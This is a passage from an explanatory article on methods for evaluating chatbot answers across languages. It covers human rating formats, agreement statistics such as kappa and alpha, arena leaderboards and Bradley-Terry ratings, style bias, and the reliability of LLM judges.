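The organisers subtitled their findings *Small models are not yet polyglots*, and Sant and colleagues' results are consistent with that. Their system scored 91.4 in English, 78.3 in Russian and 47.8 in Finnish.

### Three forms of verdict

Raters can score an answer on a scale, choose the better of two answers, or mark the errors in the text.

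| Form | What the evaluator learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, such as 1 to 7 | Roughly how good each answer is | Raters use the numbers differently |
| Side-by-side choice | Which answer is better | Both may be bad |
| Marking errors | What is wrong and where | Slow, and raters miss errors |

Rating answers on a scale is quick, and an evaluator can add a new model later without repeating the old ratings. But when most averages are near 6, as in the WMT25 results, it is hard to tell good models apart.

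People often find it easier to say which of two answers sounds more natural than to give either one a number. A strict rater and a lenient one can also make the same choice, even if their scores would differ. But the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing every pair among 16 models takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 choices per question, against 16 ratings on a scale, so evaluators usually compare only some of the pairs and estimate the rest. A rater who must choose will also pick a winner when both answers are unsafe, such as when both recommend aspirin for a six-year-old.

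PARIKSHA, a 2024 study led by Microsoft researchers, collected about 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Some were side-by-side choices and others were direct scores. The models are out of date, but few projects have had so many people judge answers in languages such as Odia and Bengali. Its successor, Samiksha, also involves communities in deciding what to test.

A hospital choosing between two chatbots may need only a side-by-side comparison of their answers, plus a minimum score in case neither is good enough. A developer who wants to repair a model learns more when raters mark the errors in its answers.

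### Marking errors in the text

Two methods of marking errors come from machine translation. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a rater highlights each error, gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and marks it as minor or major. In the version used at WMT25, a minor error counts −1 and a major one −5, and the score is the sum of these. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the rater also highlights errors and marks them as minor or major, but doesn't have to categorise them. The rater then gives the whole passage a score from 0 to 100.

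Here is an invented example. The English original is "Give your daughter plenty to drink. Call the doctor if the fever lasts more than five days." The German translation reads:

*Geben Sie deiner Tochter viel zu trinken. Rufen Sie den Arzt an, wenn das Fieber weniger als fünf Tage anhält.*

It has two errors. *Deiner* is the informal "your" in a sentence that otherwise uses the formal *Sie*, and *weniger als* means "less than", which reverses the advice.

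| | MQM | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| *deiner* | Register, minor: −1 | Minor |
| *weniger als* | Mistranslation, major: −5 | Major |
| Score | −6 | Chosen by the rater, for example 35 out of 100 |

Under MQM, raters who mark the same errors with the same severity get the same score. But a translation with six misplaced commas would also score −6, the same as the one with the reversed advice, which could harm a child. An ESA rater can give the commas 85 and the reversed advice 35, though another rater who marks the same two errors in the translation with the reversed advice might give it 20 or 50. MQM totals also grow with the length of the text, so evaluators should compare passages of similar length or divide the totals by the number of words.

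Both methods need some changes for chatbot answers. These answers have no original to check against, so raters need the guideline or answer key. The form also needs a separate place for omissions, because raters can't highlight something the answer leaves out, such as a mention of malaria.

Skilled people often mark different errors in the same text. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares separate rounds of human MQM marking on data from WMT's 2023 task. Agreement on the location of errors was at most 0.51, on a scale where 0 means that two sets of marks never overlap and 1 means that they coincide.

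The rater's skill also matters. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators marked translations that WMT's raters had already assessed with ESA.

 

The translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had found, but WMT's raters had found only 21% of the errors the translators marked. If each overlap counts as one shared error, the translators marked about 4.3 times as many errors (0.90 / 0.21). Some of the extra marks may be matters of taste, and marking more text raises coverage even when the marks are wrong. Still, evaluators who report errors per answer should say who counted them.

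### Training and overlapping ratings

Raters need to know what each score means. Van Doren and colleagues asked raters to imagine they were customers receiving the translated email. The lowest of the four scores was for a translation that would leave the customer disappointed, confused or offended, and the second lowest was for one with noticeable errors that wouldn't harm the company's image. Kocmi and colleagues described scores of 1, 3, 5 and 7 and left raters to work out what 2, 4 and 6 meant.

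Descriptions work better with anchor examples, which are real answers that already have an agreed score and an explanation. Native speakers should write or choose the anchors in each language. Translating an English anchor for "slightly unnatural" doesn't work, because the translation can remove the fault or add others. Before the real rating starts, raters score a practice set and discuss where their scores differed from the anchor scores and from one another's.

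During the actual rating, raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, and each rater should see answers from every model in random order. If one strict person rates all of Claude's answers and one lenient person rates all of Gemini's, the scores reflect the raters as much as the models.

To measure agreement, several raters must rate some of the same answers. Van Doren and colleagues had all five raters in each language rate every item, which produced 13,125 ratings for short phrases alone. A smaller project might have three people rate a random fifth of the answers and one person rate each of the rest. Showing each rater a few answers again some days later tests whether their own ratings are consistent.

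### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each accept or reject the same 100 answers. They both accept 70 and both reject 10. They disagree on the other 20, with each accepting 10 that the other rejects.

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 70 | 10 |
| First rater rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 answers, which sounds good. But each rater accepts 80% of answers, so they would often agree even if they decided at random. They would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, for a chance agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover:

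κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If the raters had both accepted 40 answers, both rejected 40 and disagreed on 20, with each rater accepting 10 of those, they would also have agreed on 80%. Chance agreement would then be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.60.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, copes with missing ratings and can count a 6 against a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

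α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the 100 answers above, alpha is about 0.38, almost the same as kappa. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when it is between about 0.67 and 0.80.

Van Doren and colleagues' raters reached an alpha of 0.45 on the short phrases. The researchers also calculated the statistician Kilem Gwet's coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected when one verdict is very common. On the 100 answers above, Gwet's coefficient would be 0.71, nearly twice kappa. The choice of statistic also made a large difference in the real data.

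| Language | Agreement before correcting for chance | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 83% | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Mandarin (Taiwan) | 81% | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Swahili | 71% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Afrikaans | 63% | 0.50 | 0.15 |

In the first column, near misses get partial credit. By alpha, the Hindi raters were among the least consistent of the 15 groups, which Van Doren and colleagues suggest may be due to differences in cultural interpretation. But before the correction for chance, the Hindi raters had the second-highest agreement. They may have given most phrases similar scores, which can make alpha low even when raters agree. Gwet's coefficient also has a very wide margin here, from 0.20 to 1 for Hindi. An evaluator should publish the raw agreement and the full table of verdicts alongside any single coefficient.

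### What low agreement can mean

Suppose a German answer about fever uses the informal *du*, and three people rate its tone 7, 7 and 3.

A rater may not have read an answer properly before scoring it. Careless raters tend to disagree with other raters and with their own earlier ratings when they see an answer again, and they miss faults planted in the answers to test them. The evaluator can drop their ratings, preferably under a rule written before anyone sees the results.

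Raters may also disagree because the rubric is vague. If it lists "appropriate tone" without defining it, one rater may judge warmth and another grammar. This kind of disagreement is concentrated in one criterion and shrinks once the evaluator defines that criterion. The evaluator then has to collect the affected ratings again, because raters gave the old ones without that definition.

The raters may also have understood the rubric but hold different standards. Perhaps the low score came from an older person who finds *du* from a stranger rude, and other older raters would agree. Clearer instructions won't remove this disagreement unless they tell raters what to think. In the DICES safety ratings, too, some of the disagreement was related to raters' backgrounds.

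To tell these apart, evaluators can ask for a short reason with each low score and record basic facts about the raters, such as age and region. They should do this before deciding whether to settle a disagreement. If two nurses disagree about a dose, a third can look it up and settle on one verdict for the answer. But the evaluator should keep the spread of scores when parents disagree about *du*.

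Discussion can also create false agreement, as when a junior nurse defers to a senior one. Raters should record their verdicts before they talk, and the evaluator should keep those verdicts and calculate agreement from them.

### Rating habits in different countries

People in different countries also use rating scales differently, so a 5 out of 7 can be mild praise in one country and a complaint in another. Survey researchers have long found that some populations choose the ends of a scale more often, while others prefer the middle or are more likely to agree with whatever a question states.

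Differences between languages are hard to interpret when different people rate each language, as they did in the WMT25 test of summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 6.51 in German and 5.44 in Japanese, and Kocmi and colleagues call Japanese the most challenging language. The Japanese summaries may well have been worse, but stricter Japanese raters would have produced the same gap.

Van Doren and colleagues adjusted for the severity of individual raters in their statistical model, but each person rated only one language, so the model can't separate a group's generosity from the quality of the translations. If raters in Taiwan are more generous as a group, that will inflate the results for the Mandarin translations, which got the highest scores.

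Evaluators often correct for differences in raters' scoring habits by rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread. This also removes any real difference in quality between languages, so it helps only with comparing models within a language. Asking raters to choose between two answers side by side has the same limit.

Comparing ratings across languages requires something that stays constant. Native speakers can plant equivalent faults in some answers in each language, such as a missing warning or a wrong form of address, and the evaluator can mix these answers in with the others to be rated. If German raters give the faulty answers an average of 5.5 and Japanese raters give them 4.5 (invented figures), at least part of a one-point gap between the languages probably comes from the raters. The faults will never be exactly equivalent, but a missing warning is a better test than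 a wrong form of address, which may offend more in Japanese than in German.

### More raters or more items

With a fixed budget, every extra rater per answer means fewer answers. The right balance depends on whether scores vary more between items or between raters. If every rater scores every item, the typical error of an average score is roughly

√( σᵢ² / n + σᵣ² / m )

where σᵢ is the standard deviation between items, σᵣ the standard deviation between raters, n the number of items and m the number of raters. The formula leaves out a smaller term for random noise in single ratings.

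Van Doren and colleagues estimated these standard deviations at 1.76 for phrases and 0.70 for raters, on the scale of their statistical model. They had 25 phrases and five raters per language, or 125 ratings for each model. The table shows what the formula gives for other ways of dividing the same 125 ratings between phrases and raters, and for 250 ratings.

| Raters | Items | Ratings | Typical error |
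|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 125 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 0.47 |
| 25 | 5 | 125 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 25 | 250 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 0.40 |

Having five raters each score 25 phrases was close to the best use of 125 ratings. Having one rater score 125 phrases would have been much worse, because that person's severity would affect every score. With five raters and 25 phrases as the starting point, doubling the phrases would help slightly more than doubling the raters.

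Averaging over several raters also makes up for modest agreement. If we treat alpha as the correlation between two raters, r, the reliability of an average over m raters is about m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r). With r = 0.45 and five raters, that is 2.25 / 2.8, or 0.80. So the averages over five people in this study were reasonably stable, even though single ratings were unreliable.

When comparing models, items usually matter more than raters. If the same people rate every model on the same items, strict raters and hard items lower all the scores alike, so their effects largely cancel out. The remaining risk is that the items happen to suit one model. The WMT25 organisers could collect ratings for only 18 summaries per model in each language. In most languages, they could separate the 17 models into only two groups, Mistral 7B and the rest.

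Van Doren and colleagues' main finding, that figurative language is a persistent problem for models, has a similar weakness. Holiday references averaged 2.20 out of 3, idioms 1.65 and puns 1.45, and the problem extended to GPT-5, the highest scorer at the time. The researchers' employer, Appen, sells human rating work and so benefits if developers distrust automatic tests, but the result is plausible, and the paper includes its guidelines and agreement figures. The larger problem is that the study used only four idioms and four puns, all from five American-style marketing emails. Fifty raters per language would make the scores for those four idioms more exact but would reveal little about how models handle other idioms.

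## Collecting preferences from the public

Recruited raters cost money for every answer they read. An arena is a website where members of the public compare answers without pay, in return for free use of many models. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

A visitor types any question, and the site picks two models and shows their answers, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor can continue the conversation before voting. The visitor can choose A or B, declare a tie, or say that both answers are bad. The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, so a company's reputation can't influence the vote.

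The French government has run a similar site, compar:IA, since October 2024. In India, the research group AI4Bharat opened an arena in November 2025 for Indian languages and everyday mixtures such as Tamil with English. Khan (2025), in *Indic LLM-Arena*, gives the example of a bottle of wine, which is a common suggestion for a housewarming present in the West but a poor one for a Hindu ceremony.

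Arenas avoid the problems of translated tests because people ask their own questions in their own words. But voters judge the answers by preference alone, without an answer key or rubric.

### From votes to ratings

The share of comparisons that a model wins is a poor basis for a ranking. A model that has won three out of three has a perfect record, and one that has met only weak opponents looks better than it is. Arenas therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each language model a rating R and predicts how often voters will prefer A to B, leaving out ties:

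P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Software then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time, while a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. To turn a win rate p into a gap in ratings, the formula is rearranged:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀( p / (1 − p) )

For a win rate of 55%, p / (1 − p) is 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.222. Its logarithm is 0.087, and multiplying by 400 gives about 35 points.

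On the Russian-language board of Arena (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in late November with 1,549 points and Claude Fable 5 ranked eighth with 1,514. For a 35-point gap, the formula predicts that voters will prefer Claude Fable 5's answer in about 45 of every 100 comparisons between the two.

The formula also predicts results between models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 in each case. Multiplying them gives odds of 2.25, so A should beat C about 69% of the time.

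Rating models from votes on pairs works only if voters want broadly similar things. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, all three models get the same rating, although every voter has a clear favourite.

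### Why small languages are hard to rank

Suppose voters prefer A to B in 55% of n votes. For the 95% interval to exclude 50%, its margin must be less than 5 points:

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / n) < 0.05, so n > 1.96² × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.05² ≈ 380

Even 380 votes will often be too few. If the true win rate is 55%, about half of all samples of that size will show a lower rate, and their confidence intervals will include 50%. An arena needs about 780 votes on the pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

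Few pairs of models get that many votes, because 176 models form 15,400 pairs. The Bradley-Terry model helps by also using votes from comparisons with other opponents, but this indirect evidence is weaker. If two models are 35 points apart and never compared directly, separating them takes roughly 760 comparisons involving each one, even if every opponent is evenly matched and its rating is known exactly.

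Vote counts vary greatly between languages. The table combines leaderboards from Arena (2026), an older French leaderboard from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), and the compar:IA votes analysed in *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). Each vote involves two models, so the average per model is twice the number of votes divided by the number of models.

| Board | Date | Votes | Models | Average votes per model |
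|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, all languages | November 2026 | 9,191,536 | 422 | 43,600 |
| Arena, Russian | November 2026 | 1,006,195 | 391 | 5,100 |
| compar:IA, French | July 2026 | 137,293 | 116 | 2,400 |
| LMArena, French | December 2025 | 51,497 | 176 | 590 |

The compar:IA row includes only French votes that chose a winner. The site's counter, which includes ties, showed about 242,000 votes in July 2026.

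LMArena's French leaderboard could hardly rank its best models, even though French is a high-resource language. The leader had 377 votes and a margin of 33 points either way, so it could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 23rd. For 23 of the 176 models, the rank interval included first place. The leaderboard has probably grown since, as the Russian one more than doubled in eleven months. More votes per model reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. In compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* (2026), the fifth-placed model had 2,221 votes in June and might still belong 18 places lower.

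Smaller languages have much less data. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,067 prompts in German and 384 in Arabic as of February 2026, when the site offered 104 models. Those models form 5,356 pairs. If every Arabic prompt had led to a vote, there would have been just enough votes to distinguish between the two models in one pair.

The Indian arena opened without a ranking. Khan announced it without giving a vote count and promised a leaderboard once there were enough votes to reduce the uncertainty. Waiting is the right decision, though developers have no result in the meantime. Recruiting raters, as *PARIKSHA* (2024) did, can be quicker for such languages.

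### Who votes

Nobody knows exactly who compar:IA's voters are, because the site requires no account and records no age, occupation or region. Termignon and colleagues say that its users tend to be people already interested in AI, and that outreach through schools and universities reinforces this. Science and education account for 32% of the topics. Users know that the site may publish their prompts, so they are often reluctant to ask about confidential work.

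The argument for this design is that anyone can take part, and that unpaid volunteers ask what they want to know rather than completing a task for money. But without information about the voters, nobody can give more weight to votes from underrepresented groups.

Some research datasets instead recruit fewer participants and collect much more information about each. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, surveyed them about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, and linked every rating to the rater's profile. It included samples that matched the British and American populations on census data. The models they rated are now out of date. All the participants spoke English, so the dataset provides no evidence about how people judge answers in Hausa or Turkish.

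*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which covers more languages than PRISM. About 66% of its comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi rather than English. The median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn what one person consistently prefers.

At least ten people also judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. An arena normally gets only one vote on each pair of answers, from the person who asked the question, so researchers can't calculate inter-rater agreement or tell whether two groups of voters have different preferences or just ask different questions.

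Community Alignment also found that models' usual answers to a prompt were too similar for people to express their different preferences, so it used sets of answers generated to differ from one another. An arena has the same problem whenever two models give nearly the same advice, because voters can then choose only by presentation.

Knowing who the voters are doesn't help much if a group casts too few votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that different groups in LMArena's data can have opposite preferences between the same two models. It also uses HUMAINE, a set of 174,000 votes that records voters' age, country, ethnicity and politics. One ethnic group cast only 1,392 of the votes on the 15 models the paper compares, or about 13 for each pair of models.

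*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) objects that a single ranking assumes all users have the same preferences. A 55% win rate could mean that every voter finds the two models almost equally good, or that 55% of voters always prefer one model and 45% always prefer the other. In the second case, the winner would serve many people badly.

### Bold text and unchecked facts

How an answer is presented is linked to whether it wins. Zilinskas and colleagues found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after accounting for which models wrote the two answers and for other formatting. The figure fell to 11%, which equals about 18 points on the rating scale, once they also accounted for length and language. Longer answers had 8% higher odds of winning, and answers with more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds.

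An arena can adjust for this by adding a term for the difference in style to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the ratings reflect the preferences that style doesn't explain. In compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

The evidence doesn't support treating the adjusted ranking as the true one. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Across 38 models, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after adjusting for length and language as well. The difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance.

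Formatting can also make an answer better. Bold text, for example, may help a worried parent find the signs that call for an ambulance faster. Researchers would have to show people the same content with and without formatting to separate what is useful from what is decoration. Until they do, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems sensible because the choice between them can move a model 46 places.

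Factual errors are a more serious problem, because people often ask questions they don't know the answer to. Suppose a parent in Kano asks about a sick child and gets two answers, one in warm, fluent Hausa advising them to wait three days and one in clumsy Hausa advising a malaria test now. The parent may well vote for the first. compar:IA warns that its ranking reflects users' subjective preferences, not whether the answers are true.

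In response to doubts about its voters, *Chatbot Arena* (2024) checked the quality of the votes and found them highly consistent with experts' judgements. This is good evidence that most people were not clicking at random. It is weaker evidence about votes on today's models, whose mistakes are probably harder to spot, and we can't assume the same consistency in languages with few voters.

### Testing many versions in private

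A laboratory can enter several unreleased versions of a model in an arena, look at their ratings and publish only the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised LMArena for allowing this and for letting laboratories withdraw results they didn't like.

The winning version may lead partly because it is better than the others. The rest of its lead is luck, which matters most where votes are scarce. If 20 equally good versions each had a margin of error of 33 points, as the leader of the French board does, the highest score among them would be about 31 points too high on average.

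LMArena saw private testing as a benefit to its users. Its *Celebrating Community Impact* lists more than 300 pre-release tests among the site's achievements. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site later began marking the score of a model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release, a practice in place since September 2025.

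This partly answers the criticism. New votes are a fresh sample, so the effect of a lucky start should fade as they accumulate. But the label doesn't show how many versions the laboratory tried, and it doesn't prevent a laboratory from using the tests to learn what arena voters like, such as bold text.

### Why language boards are not comparable

With enough votes, an arena can show which models its own users prefer on the questions they choose to ask. A company building a general French chatbot could reasonably use compar:IA to draw up a shortlist, but a clinic in Kano, Nigeria, would learn very little from it.

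An arena can't show how good the answers are in one language compared with another. Only differences between ratings affect the predicted votes, so adding 100 points to every model on a board would change no prediction. Each arena therefore chooses its own starting point. In Zilinskas and colleagues' analysis, for example, the average rating is 1,000 by definition. Gemini 4 Carbon's ratings of 1,549 on Arena's Russian board and 1,526 on the board for all languages therefore don't show that it is better in Russian.

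Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 64% of the time in both English and Hausa, but both models give excellent answers in English and poor ones in Hausa. A leads B by 100 points on both leaderboards, so the ratings don't show that Hausa speakers are getting worse answers. Giving one model the same fixed rating on every leaderboard wouldn't help, because that would assume the model is equally good in every language.

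Readers can compare the gap between the same two models across leaderboards, as long as they treat it as a difference in preference. Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Fable 5 by 35 points in Russian and 22 overall, which correspond to win rates of 55% and 53%.

How often people press the "both are bad" button is a better indication of how good the answers are. If Hausa speakers pressed it in 40% of comparisons and English speakers in 10% (invented figures), the Hausa answers would probably be worse. But one group might be asking harder questions or have higher standards, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards rise over time. Accuracy on the same questions is a firmer basis for comparing languages, though it has its own problems.

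## Having language models rate the answers

Human raters are slow and expensive, and public votes are scarce in most languages, so many evaluators use an LLM judge. The best judges rank models in nearly the same order as people do, but they are much less reliable when rating individual answers. Their mistakes also vary with the language, so a model can get the same score in two languages while giving worse answers in one.

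### Setting up a judge

An evaluator sets up a judge by writing a prompt, which usually contains a role, a rubric, the question, the answer and a format for the verdict. For the Hausa answer about a child's fever, the prompt might tell the model to act as a Nigerian children's nurse, check whether the answer recommends a malaria test within 24 hours, and reply "pass" or "fail" with a one-sentence explanation.

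Rating scales vary in length. In the WMT25 task, Kocmi and colleagues gave the judges the same 1-to-7 scale as the human raters and ran them separately for each criterion. Sant and colleagues had Gemma 4, a Google model, score answers from 1 to 3 with a short explanation. Simpler verdicts seem more consistent. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) found that judges usually agreed with themselves across languages more often when they answered yes or no than when they graded from 1 to 5.

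The evaluator also decides whether to show the judge a reference answer, one already known to be good. Sant and colleagues provided none and instructed the judge to consider only the question and the candidate answer. A judge without a reference has to rely on its own knowledge, which led the judge in the Igbo study to rate cultural accuracy far too highly.

The instructions to the rating model can be in English or in the language of the answers. Fu and Liu wrote theirs in English and named the language of the answers in the prompt.

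Judges can also be swayed by the order in which they see two answers, and they tend to prefer longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. An evaluator can show each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. Choosing a judge whose developer has no model in the test reduces the risk of self-preference.

### Ranking models and judging single answers

To test a judge, researchers have it score answers that people have already rated. Kocmi and colleagues tested 13 models as judges this way, using the human ratings of open-ended answers from 16 models in ten languages.

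System-level pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs that a judge's average scores put in the same order as the human averages. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT 4.1 did best, with 0.95, or about 114 of the 120 possible pairs among sixteen models.

Many of those pairs were easy, because the six weakest models trailed the rest. Suppose a judge correctly ordered all 75 pairs that include one of those six and guessed at random on the 45 pairs among the top ten. It would score (75 + 22.5) / 120 = 0.81 on average. The best judges did clearly better than that, but 0.95 overstates how well they can tell two good models apart.

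Item-level accuracy compares the answers that different models gave to the same question. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed the version that Kocmi and colleagues used. For each pair of answers, the human scores say that one is better, that the other is better, or that they are tied. The judge gets credit only for the same verdict:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied by both) / all pairs

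Here are invented scores for four answers to one question:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Judge's score | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The judge matches the human verdict on four of the six pairs, so its accuracy is 0.67. Its two errors are ranking A above B, which the human rater had tied, and tying B with C. It never ranks an answer above one that the human rater thought was better.

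The best judges in the WMT25 task scored 0.57 on this measure. Each comparison has three possible results, so a judge that picked among them at random would be right a third of the time. A judge that gave every answer the same score would be right about every tied pair. In one set of English-to-German translations that Deutsch and colleagues examined, 53% of pairs were tied, so that judge would have scored 0.53. Whether a score is poor therefore depends on how often the human raters tied.

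The best judges' item-level accuracy of 0.57 is easier to interpret when compared with the 0.45 scored by Mistral 7B, the weakest judge in the WMT25 task. Mistral 7B could hardly rank whole models. Its system-level accuracy was 0.55, and guessing would score about 0.50 because ties between models are rare. On single answers, then, the best judges were only 0.12 better than a judge that was nearly guessing. An evaluator should also calculate how well one human rater matches another on the same measure, because people disagree about single answers too.

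A judge can be this unreliable about single answers and still rank models well because random errors average out. Suppose its score for one answer is typically 1.5 points away from the human score, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Averaged over the 460 answers that people rated for each model, the typical error falls to 1.5 / √460 = 0.07 points.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias, though. If the judge gives long answers higher marks and one model writes long answers, more questions will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Kocmi and colleagues suspected something similar in the summarisation task, where GPT 4.1 gave perfect marks to nearly all the summaries from four to nine of the models. It still ranked the models well, so they questioned whether it was responding to the summaries' quality or to some other feature of the text.

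| GPT 4.1 as judge | System-level accuracy | Item-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answers | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Summaries | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Translations | 0.83 | 0.49 |

The translation figures use slightly different versions of the two measures, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. In all three tasks, the judge was much more useful for choosing between models than it would be for deciding whether a particular answer is safe to send to a parent.

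### One correct answer in 25 languages

A fair judge should pass a correct answer in any language. Fu and Liu tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse, which developers have since replaced. They used five tasks covering 25 languages. The judges saw only reference answers from parallel datasets, so every answer was supposed to be correct and only the language changed.

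Fu and Liu treated each language as a rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They give the average as about 0.3, but their detailed results average lower, at 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Verdicts in European languages such as Spanish and German matched the English ones best. On maths problems, one judge's verdicts in Telugu had almost no relation to its verdicts in English (0.002).

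Kappa exaggerates the problem for tasks in which nearly all the verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 passed 97.7% of the answers in a reading test, so its verdicts in two languages would match about 95% of the time by chance. Reversing the kappa formula shows how often the verdicts really matched:

observed agreement = chance + kappa × (1 − chance)

| Judge and task | Answers passed | Kappa | Agreement by chance | Observed agreement |
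|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading test | 97.7% | 0.14 | 95% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, reading test | 92.0% | 0.37 | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 55% | 79% |
| Aya Expanse, maths | 56.3% | 0.19 | 51% | 60% |

On the reading test, GPT-4o has a higher kappa than GPT-3.5, but its verdicts changed with the language more often. Aya Expanse's maths verdicts are inconsistent by either measure. A few of its rejections may have been right, because the maths problems come from MGSM, which includes the mistranslated German question about glasses.

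The study can't show whether the judges notice wrong answers, because it included no deliberately wrong answers, so a judge that passed everything would have looked perfect. Fu and Liu explain that wrong answers that match across languages are hard to find.

### Choosing the judge and wording the prompt

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found that the choice of judge matters more than the judge's prompt, which evaluators often put a lot of work into. They tested nine kinds of prompt in 27 languages, 20 of them African, on four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models gave 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5, mostly to reference texts written by people.

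The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores and the kind of prompt only 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from prompts affecting some judges differently from others. A prompt that works well with one judge may therefore work badly with another.

Translating the instructions into the language of the answers, for example, raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32, although the answers were the same. Aya Expanse's score fell by 1.56 points in Hausa and 2.16 in Yoruba.

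Mehrabi and colleagues also compared the judges with people who had rated translations in 11 African languages. In the last two columns, 1 means the judge ranked the translations in the same order as the people did, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

| Judge | Change in score with translated instructions | Agreement with people, English instructions | Agreement with people, translated instructions |
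|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.83 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.32 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Translating the instructions moved Gemma 3's ratings closer to the human ratings and Aya Expanse's further from them, so the effect isn't just a shift in how generously each model scores.

The size of the shifts is harder to interpret. With the plainest English prompt, Gemma 3 gave the reference answers to factual questions an average of only 2.29 out of 5. Its scores rose to the level of the other judges' scores with the other kinds of prompt, including English ones. Much of the 0.83 shift may therefore come from Gemma 3's unusually low scores with one English prompt. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only a few languages, such as French and Persian, so a badly translated prompt could explain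 part of Aya Expanse's fall in Yoruba.

Scores also varied much more between low-resource languages. Average translation scores differed by at most 0.13 points among the four high-resource languages and by as much as 1.60 among the low-resource ones. But most of that spread probably reflects real differences in quality, because one of the datasets contained machine translations, some of them poor. Without that dataset, language explained 3% of the variation in translation scores, down from 32.5%.

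### Judges that nobody checked

Evaluators can find these problems by comparing the judge's ratings with people's ratings in every language they test, but many don't. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, but only 33 that used them to evaluate text in several languages or in low-resource languages.

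Of those 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or an answer key in at least one language. One of the 23 used its judge in five languages but checked it only in English, where checking is least likely to be needed. Eight papers did not check the judge, and three of these judged answers in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba. Fifteen papers relied on a single family of models, most often OpenAI's GPT models.

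The survey describes earlier evidence that having language models rate answers is risky. GPT-4 gave higher scores than people did when human raters disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. PARIKSHA found that language model judges agreed less with people about Bengali and Odia answers, and about answers that depended on local culture. Self-preference, where a model favors its own answers, is also harder to avoid in a small language, because few models can write it well and the same model may both write and judge the answers.

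The survey ends with a checklist for researchers, which asks among other things:

- In which languages did you use the judge, and in which did you validate it?
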